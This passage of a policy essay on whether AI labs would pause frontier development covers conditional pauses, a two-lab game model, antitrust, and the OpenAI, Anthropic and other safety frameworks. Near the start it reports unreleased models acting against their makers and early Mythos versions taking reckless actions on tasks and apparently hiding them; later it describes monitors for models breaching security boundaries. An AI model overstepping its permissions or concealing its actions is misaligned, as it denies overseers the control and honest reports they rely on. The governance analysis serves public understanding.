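Withholding a model protects much less against the risk that the model itself will act against its makers' wishes, as the attack on Hugging Face by unreleased models showed. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

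Mythos shows the difficulty. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the public learned that it was too dangerous to release. The company had first held the model back from internal use for a new 24-hour alignment review, a restraint that the earlier cases lacked. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, while employees were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic had struggled to test in advance for what the model might do on long tasks with network access.

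Anthropic trusted Mythos with more than earlier models because it was usually more reliable. Staff used it widely, often giving it more tools and permissions and checking on it less often, according to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. In rare cases, however, the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of Mythos sometimes appeared to hide that they had done so. Nearly all the severe incidents involved those earlier versions. Anthropic considered the final model greatly improved, but the company's own systems had already been exposed to the earlier ones.

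Mills reports that some people at the labs now want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That would prevent a good deal of misuse, but it would also leave the most powerful models with the companies that are least sure they can control them.

### Is lost revenue still a sacrifice?

Defenders reply that giving up revenue is a real cost, even if work continues inside the company. Sales pay for the computers and researchers behind the next model, so a lab that sells less may eventually build more slowly. Amodei made this case in his October reply to Calvin. He listed costly choices Anthropic had made in the past year, including delaying Mythos, adopting strict biological safeguards and refusing to sell to companies based in China, and argued that they far outweighed Calvin's complaints. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced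 several of them.

The reply refutes the claim that labs never put safety before sales. It is harder to say how much Anthropic lost by restricting Mythos. The company was worth around $380 billion when it announced the restriction, and Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, suggested that the decision could benefit the company in the long run. By September its expected valuation had risen about fivefold. It might have risen further if Anthropic had sold Mythos openly, but investors did not punish the company for its caution.

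Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but a training pause would require a different sacrifice. Withholding Mythos did not stop Anthropic from building its next model, as a full pause would.

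## The case that a lab will stop only if its rivals do

Some people, between the sceptics and the optimists, think a lab would accept a long pause, but only if its competitors paused too. Most lab leaders now say something like this. This position lets them call for a slowdown while training their next model without contradicting themselves, so it matters whether they mean it. Labs have already made short pauses alone, so the condition applies to pauses long enough for a lab to fall behind its competitors.

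### From OpenAI's Charter to Anthropic's June report

OpenAI published an early version in its 2018 Charter. The company feared that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

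This differs from the condition labs state today. Under the Charter, OpenAI would stop because a rival was about to build AGI first, and it would then help that rival continue, so nobody would need to verify that anyone else had stopped. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was careful enough to deserve help, and a company that believes it is the most careful may never find a rival that qualifies. The clause also gives the leading lab no reason to pause.

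By 2026, the condition for stopping was that rivals stop too. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop alone, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Anthropic set out the condition most fully in June in *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and the co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed for checking on other developers and the others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

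Favaro and Clark wrote that a coordinated pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each with a way to confirm that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that cheated could take the lead. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify such agreements, but added that these took decades to build. One lab could pause immediately, Favaro and Clark wrote, but that would mostly change who is in front.

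Anthropic's statement "We expect that we would" is a forecast rather than a commitment. It depends on a verification system that nobody has built, and Anthropic cannot break its word until one exists. The company did promise that its research institute would help build one, which could bring that condition closer to being met.

### What lab employees asked for in July

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July, asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the letter was more modest than some of the headlines about it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he signed because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for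 one.

Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter had 1,224 signatures a day after publication, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324. An early tally found 546 signatories from Anthropic (9.8% of its employees on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind division (1.9%). The share was much higher among senior staff. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, was conspicuously absent.

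Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, officially endorsed the letter. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", while Anthropic pointed to its June report and the need for tools.

Employees gave up little by signing, since they were asking the government to act and two of the labs agreed with them. The letter is better evidence of what insiders believe about one another. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he signed because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", so the labs had to coordinate to survive.

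### What the labs agreed to in September

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei turned the idea into a three-step plan, though he wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order. Anthropic took the first step, embedded evaluators, on its own. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

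Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest of the three would be a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, though even that would fall short of a pause. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent, and argued that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little.

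The leaders of three rival labs replied the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, which surprised people because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. At half past twelve, Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but that the details "need working through".

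Of those who replied, only Altman made a specific promise, which was that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Days before the essay, OpenAI had said it wanted to work with other frontier labs with or without government support, according to ABC News. Musk and Hassabis welcomed the plan without committing their companies to any part of it. Two labs had now agreed to admit outside evaluators, but nobody had accepted a limit on the rate of progress or a procedure for deciding when to slow down.

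David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture".

### Antitrust law and the White House Accord

One answer to Sacks is that a joint slowdown may be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and a deal between labs to improve their products more slowly could look like one even if its purpose were safety. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

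AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That is, officials suspected the leading companies of trying to protect themselves from competition. Industry critics Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

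The legal risk is real. Within about a week of the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Publicly agreeing that slower progress would be good is very different from making a deal to slow down, and the September statements contain little that resembles a deal. Even so, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing specifics with each other.

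Antitrust law restricts agreements between labs, but it does not stop a lab from pausing alone, pausing because it has seen a rival do so, or obeying a government order. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, has suggested a middle route through Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. That section lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the companies some protection from antitrust suits. Under Hammond's proposal, the labs would share security practices, pay for independent evaluation and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays.

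The government has instead sponsored a looser agreement. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of it. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal requirement, although Trump called it "morally binding".

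None of these measures limits the pace of development, so Zuckerberg did not contradict himself by signing the accord in the same month that he rejected an industrywide slowdown. The regular meetings may prove more useful, since the labs could use them to work out the terms of a pause, if they dare to discuss one. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

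### China as a condition

An agreement between American labs would still leave out China. In September Amodei argued that democracies could slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, but that any further delay would let those projects pull ahead. On that view, American labs could slow down for a while without China's consent.

He was stricter about a full pause, writing in a post on 6 December that the American industry should not pause unless China did too, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quotes him as saying that the pause would have to be "truly global" and "verifiable". He thought it could give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work. He called the chances of China joining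 "very low", but added that "we should try". He thought it more realistic that democracies would adopt controls that also hold China back, and that China would limit its own AI because powerful systems threaten the Communist Party.

So the most prominent supporter of a conditional pause does not expect its condition to be met. This does not make him insincere, but it makes his support for a global pause very weak evidence about whether Anthropic will ever pause for long.

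Some forecasters think China is less of an obstacle than this suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies distil American models, which means they train their own systems on the stronger models' answers, and they could also steal American models and algorithms. Weaker American models would give them less to copy. A month's delay in the United States would then shorten the American lead by less than a month, at least while Chinese labs depend on American work.

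The group also proposes a condition that would let the United States move first. The government would set a limit on risk that American companies could meet without falling behind China. It would tighten the limit if China introduced similar rules and relax it if China sped up. In the group's worked example, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and American regulation alone lowers this to around 40%. These figures are only illustrative, but if the real ones were similar, waiting for China before doing anything would be very dangerous.

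### A worked example with two labs

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when pausing "only if the others do" is a sensible policy for a lab and when it is a bluff. Two equally strong labs must each choose to race or pause without knowing the other's choice. Leading alone is worth 100 to a lab, and sharing the lead is worth 50. A lab that pauses while the other races gets 0. If a disaster happens, each lab loses an amount L, whichever lab caused it. The chance of disaster is 20% if both race, 15% if only one does and 2% if neither does.

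A lab can expect the following, once the chance of disaster is taken into account:

| | The rival races | The rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab races** | 50 − 0.20L | 100 − 0.15L |
| **The lab pauses** | 0 − 0.15L | 50 − 0.02L |

If the rival races, a lab that pauses gives up its half of the lead, worth 50, but lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 15%, which is worth 0.05L. Pausing is better only if 0.05L is more than 50, so L must be above 1,000.

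Now suppose the rival will pause. If the lab pauses too, it again gives up 50, because it shares a lead it could have had to itself. But the chance of disaster falls from 15% to 2%, which is worth 0.13L. Pausing is better if L is above 50 ÷ 0.13, or about 385.

The size of L therefore determines how each lab behaves. Below about 385, a lab races whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab would be better off by 0.18L if both paused. A lab in this range may sign an agreement to pause, but it will cheat unless something stops it. Above 1,000, a lab pauses even if the other races.

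When L is between 385 and 1,000, a lab pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. A lab in this range is sincere when it says it will stop only if its rival does. Two such labs could both pause or both race, and neither would gain by changing course alone. The higher L is, the less trust they need. At an L of 500, a lab should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than 62.5% likely to pause, while at 900, 7% is enough. Verification is therefore most valuable to labs that are only moderately afraid.

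### What shifts the limits

The lower limit is what a lab loses by pausing alongside its rival, divided by the fall in risk when the second lab pauses. The upper limit is what it loses by pausing alone, divided by the fall in risk when the first lab pauses.

A short pause changes both limits a lot. Suppose a lab that pauses alone for a few weeks ends up with 40 instead of 0, and its rival gets 60 instead of 100. If the chances of disaster stayed the same, the limits would fall to about 77 and 200. In practice, a short pause also removes less of the danger, which raises the limits again. Still, a lab that refuses to pause indefinitely on its own could be quite willing to pause for six weeks, which is roughly how the leading labs behaved in 2026.

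Evidence that disaster is more likely also lowers the limits. If all three chances of disaster doubled, the limits would halve to about 192 and 500, and a lab with an L of 600 would go from pausing only if its rivals do to pausing alone, even if its values stayed the same. L rises with legal liability, up to the point of bankruptcy, and with the founders' fear for their own lives.

The argument depends most on how much a lone pause achieves. With many labs in the race, one stopping may hardly reduce the danger. If it lowered the chance of disaster only from 20% to 19%, a lab would need an L above 5,000 to pause alone. But if it lowered the chance to 10%, a lab would pause alone at any L above 500 and would join a rival's pause only at an L above 625. Between those figures, each lab would want to pause only if its rival did not, and at no L would a lab have reason to wait for the other. Pausing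 only if rivals do therefore makes sense only if most of the safety comes from the last lab to stop.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the situation is already so dangerous that stopping alone is rational, and that one lab's stopping makes it easier for others to follow. His second point holds in the model if the labs can see each other's choices, because a lab whose L is between 385 and 1,000 does best to stop if it sees its rival stop. The first lab then doesn't need to negotiate, since it can pause publicly and start again if nobody follows.

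This fails if the rival's L is below 385, or if the first lab cannot tell whether the rival has stopped. Irving concedes that his conclusion depends on how great the danger is. In August, Mowshowitz did not think the danger was great enough yet, but he was "a lot less confident" of this than he had been two weeks before.

### An excuse for never stopping

A lab that promises to stop if its rivals do can keep its promise forever without stopping. The promise requires nothing of the lab until its rivals act, and the lab has some say in whether they have done enough, because it can ask for one more participant or a stricter check. If every lab makes the same promise, they can all keep racing without breaking it.

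Outsiders also cannot tell from a lab's statements whether it is sincere or bluffing. In the model, a lab with an L below 385 would most prefer that its rival stop while it kept racing, so it too would publicly call for a joint pause.

In an August letter, Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, and quoted earlier statements in which each company said it would stop if its models became too dangerous to control. None of the passages he quoted made stopping depend on rivals, though some frameworks had clauses about competitors elsewhere.

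The labs' best reply is that a lone pause may give the lead to a more dangerous rival. Favaro and Clark argue that if a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up, it "could leave everyone less safe". The model leaves this out because it treats the two labs as equally dangerous. Suppose instead that the rival is so careless that the chance of disaster is 22% if it races alone, compared with 20% if both labs race. Pausing would then raise the risk, so even a lab that feared disaster above all else could be right to continue.

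But this defence holds only if the rival is close enough to take the lead during the pause and is really less careful. Two labs may each believe they are the more careful one, but they cannot both be right. A lab in second place has no lead to hand over. It can say that falling further behind would reduce its influence, but that is a weaker reason to keep building something it believes could be catastrophic.

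## What the written safety frameworks require

No leading lab has both written down what would make it stop development and let someone other than its own chief executive decide when it could resume. OpenAI's framework requires a halt in some circumstances, but OpenAI's leaders can decide when the halt ends. Anthropic's framework lists protections that the company plans to provide, alongside a more demanding list that it does not promise to follow unilaterally. California can now fine a company for breaking its published framework, but the company can legally change the framework first.

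METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies. They differ in what the company must do when a dangerous model lacks the protections it needs.

### OpenAI's instruction to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

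The instruction for Critical models is almost identical in all three areas. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard". This applies to building the model, not just releasing it.

But the wording leaves a lot open. The instruction appears in a column headed "guidelines". OpenAI does not define "development", so it is unclear whether the term includes safety research on the finished model. It also gives examples of adequate safeguards only for the High level. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical models. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached that level. But it designated its model Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, when the April 2025 version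 was still in force, and has published no replacement since.

### A model reaches "Critical"

A model that OpenAI is training counts as Critical for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework if, when equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

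OpenAI first has to find out that the model has this ability. The framework requires tests before deployment, including the deployment of a significant new agent that only OpenAI's staff will use. It requires tests during training only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage, and OpenAI chooses when to run them. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, so that refusals do not hide what it can do.

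The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold, but the committee makes an overall judgement and is not bound by those scores. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more research, such as tests by outside experts.

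If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified the standard of protection. Under a literal reading of this rule, OpenAI could end the halt just by writing the standard down. But a separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI would also have to put adequate safeguards in place before resuming. The framework sets no minimum length for the halt and doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the restart.

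OpenAI has already had to interpret these rules. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. *Path to Astra* (2026), which confirmed the designation, says that a model at this level "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release". On this reading, the framework forbids work that lacks enough protection but allows the rest.

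The two readings could lead to pauses of very different lengths. Under OpenAI's reading, a company with secure computers ready could continue some of its training without a break, but under the literal reading it would have to stop everything until it had defined the standard.

*Path to Astra* also suggests what the missing standard might contain. OpenAI wrote that it had to prevent criminals from using such a model to attack well-protected systems. Both inside the company and after release, it also had to guard against the model taking harmful actions on its own, and to detect and contain any such action quickly. But these are goals, and an outsider could not use them to check whether OpenAI had been right to restart.

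### Who can end the halt at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decisions. That person also chooses the group's members and chair, and may accept any risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. Leaders can also decide without the group. The framework states that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", which means that it cannot block a decision by delaying its advice.

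Only the board can overrule them. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". But the board has to choose to use this power, and the chief executive can restart training without asking it first.

Employees can apply some pressure. They can request a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold very sensitive details. They can also report suspected violations of the framework. A chief executive who ignored the group's advice would therefore find it hard to hide this from employees.

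OpenAI's framework also says that if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that system's risk area. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

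The clause does not mention the halt, but it could shorten one. OpenAI may resume once its safeguards are good enough, so a lower requirement would let it resume sooner. If a rival released a powerful hacking model with almost no protection, OpenAI could argue that a second such model with somewhat better safeguards would add little further danger. The argument might be correct, but OpenAI would be judging its own case, and being "more protective" than such a rival is a low standard.

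### Anthropic's two lists

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy no longer contains the original 2023 version's pledge to pause, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes.

The current policy separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A table lists four dangerous situations:

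- An AI system could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons.
- A system could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- Companies or governments rely heavily on a system that could sabotage their work.
- A system could fully automate research in important fields, or greatly speed it up.

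For each situation, one column gives Anthropic's own plan and another gives its recommendations for all frontier developers. The recommendations are stricter and generally require a developer to make "a strong argument" that its system will not cause or enable a catastrophe. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason, which Favaro and Clark also gave in June, is that less careful labs would set the pace if a careful lab stopped alone.

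The row on automated research shows how much the two columns can differ. Anthropic tests for this mainly in AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also meets the threshold if automation is the probable cause and further acceleration seems likely.

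Anthropic defines a doubling in the speed of progress as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as well, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a single year would have to match that, rather than bring an 18-fold gain, to count as double speed.

Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic promises to pursue ambitious security projects and to record and analyse all critical AI development work inside the company. It also promises to test its models' alignment systematically, improve its own attempts to defeat its safeguards, and publish reports that at least one independent expert has reviewed. These measures could be valuable protections, but none of them requires Anthropic to halt development.

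Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue that even a hostile government could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. It should also restrict what its own staff can do with the model, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic therefore recognises the danger of leaving one person in control, but presents these restrictions as a goal for the industry.

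OpenAI's framework sets its Critical level for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress that stays five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Anthropic would therefore act at a lower speed of progress than OpenAI, but OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at its threshold and Anthropic's plan does not.

Anthropic makes some promises that depend on its competitors. In an appendix to its policy, it commits to following the industry recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. Time magazine reported in February 2026, when the third version of the policy appeared, that Anthropic had also promised to delay development if its leaders believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is the closest the policy comes to a promise to stop alone. The promise is reasonable, since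 a leading company has some time to spare, but it applies only if Anthropic's leaders hold both beliefs.

The two labs' clauses also have opposite defaults when a lab does not know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must keep its full safeguards unless it confirms that a rival has been less careful, while Anthropic does not have to follow the stricter list unless it is confident that its rivals are following it. This uncertainty is normal because labs keep much of their work secret, and OpenAI's wording is stronger when it exists.

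Anthropic's policy leaves the decision to the company, which must publish why it believes its models' benefits justify the risks. The company sets out its goals for improving safety in a separate roadmap and calls them "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the company reviews a model before staff use it. Such a review could delay internal use, which many release rules do not cover.

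Part of the policy took effect in November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. Under the structure described above, reaching a threshold requires Anthropic to carry out its own planned protections, but not to stop training.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Version in force** | Version 2, April 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
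| **What triggers the strictest response** | A Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | AI that can replace the company's researchers, or that doubles the speed of AI progress |
| **What the company must then do** | Halt development until it has specified a standard of protection, and have adequate safeguards during development | Carry out its planned protections and publish a reviewed report |
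| **Who decides** | The chief executive or a person the chief executive appoints, after advice from an internal group | The company, which publishes its reasons |
| **How rivals affect the duty** | A careless rival may allow weaker safeguards | Careful rivals commit the company to stricter ones |
| **What permits a restart** | Leaders accept that the safeguards are sufficient | No general halt, so no general rule for restarting |

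### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three large American labs published frameworks in 2025 that focus mainly on model release. This section describes the 2025 texts, and the companies may have changed the wording since.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews the argument that the model is safe before releasing it to the public. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company also does this review before large-scale internal use. This covers a danger from internal use that a release rule misses, but it does not by itself stop training. In the previous version, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures.

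Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also published in February 2025, went further on paper by promising to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. If a model only made such an attack significantly easier, Meta would not release it. The word "uniquely" works like a competitor clause, because the duty to stop might never apply if a rival's model already made the same attack possible.

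xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, in which it set numerical targets for its models' behaviour. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous requests about subjects such as biological weapons. An outsider can check a number more easily than a "strong argument". But the target measures how often a model refuses to help, and a model that refuses its users may still be dangerous to the company that is training it.

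Of the three companies' promises, only Meta's clearly covers building a model. Each company had also made itself the judge of whether its models had met the conditions.

### OpenAI's newer rules for stopping

Since August, OpenAI has issued several rules that are more precise than its framework. One covers monitoring of RL training and of tests in which models use tools. If the monitoring system finds that a model has probably broken through an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the training or test unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

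This rule has a clear trigger and a deadline, and teams do not have to prove danger before they stop. But it covers only one activity at a time, so a false alarm disrupts little work. It does not require anyone to stop building a more powerful model, even if the model is too capable.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader requirement, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", detailed arguments backed by evidence, of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. Such a rule would reverse the usual burden of proof, because training would stop unless the company could show that continuing was safe. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn its guidelines into formal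 practice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI may stop training or withhold release if the evidence is not good enough, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

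OpenAI has also built a central control system that can halt output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞 reports that the system works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into a program. Frontier models used in research also stop if the control system itself fails. But OpenAI has still not published a precise rule for when its leaders must order a long pause.

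### What state law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the law does not require any lab to promise a pause.

However, under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework, and a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A million dollars is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions, so the lawsuit and the publicity would probably deter violations more than the fine would.

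The law applies to the document that a company has named as its framework under the act, which may not be its best-known one. OpenAI has named its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its top level of cyber ability almost exactly as the *Preparedness Framework* defines Critical, but it omits the instruction to "halt further development."

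The legal document has a more general rule. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve the model for "continued development and internal use". This implies that development needs approval, but OpenAI does not say it will stop development if the risk is unacceptable. The document covers much smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

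Anthropic makes a similar separation, calling its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a "voluntary framework" and dealing with California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The news site TensorFeed describes OpenAI's legal framework as "the subset that the law can actually hold it to". Both companies' best-known promises are therefore in documents that neither presents as its SB 53 framework.

Those promises still have some legal significance. OpenAI states that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers of the legal one to the other for details of how it makes decisions. California also forbids frontier developers to make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If OpenAI broke its instruction to halt and publicly claimed to have followed it, the state might have a case about the claim. The state's case would be weaker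 if OpenAI admitted what it had done.

A company may also lawfully rewrite its framework before it breaks a promise. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it does not need the state's permission. Suppose a lab's framework requires it to stop training at a certain threshold, and a model is about to reach it. On a plain reading of the law, the lab could remove the requirement on 1 March, continue training on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. Continuing past the threshold before changing the framework would be a violation.

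OpenAI's procedure follows the same timetable. Its lawyers oversee changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and material ones go to the board's safety committee "for oversight". The company then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them. The public may therefore learn of a weaker rule only after the company has begun to use it. The framework's web page has changed at least once since, on 10 September, but ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks such documents, found that only the formatting changed.

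New York will become the second state able to enforce such rules when its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Faster reporting would make it harder for a lab to hide the kind of accident that led to the summer's pauses, but the lab would still decide whether to pause.

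## How the promises changed as models neared the thresholds

A promise to pause has little value if the lab weakens it whenever it is about to apply, which is what sceptics expect. Anthropic's policy is the best place to check for this, because the company has published every version since 2023 and its models have reached or approached several of the thresholds. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Some revisions added duties and others removed them, but most of the rules that could have stopped a training run became weaker.

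### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety rules for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy, which it said the company was adopting "unilaterally".

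Anthropic said it would test a model every three months, and also each time its effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning while the model still had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Effective compute could then quadruple between two tests without reaching that level.

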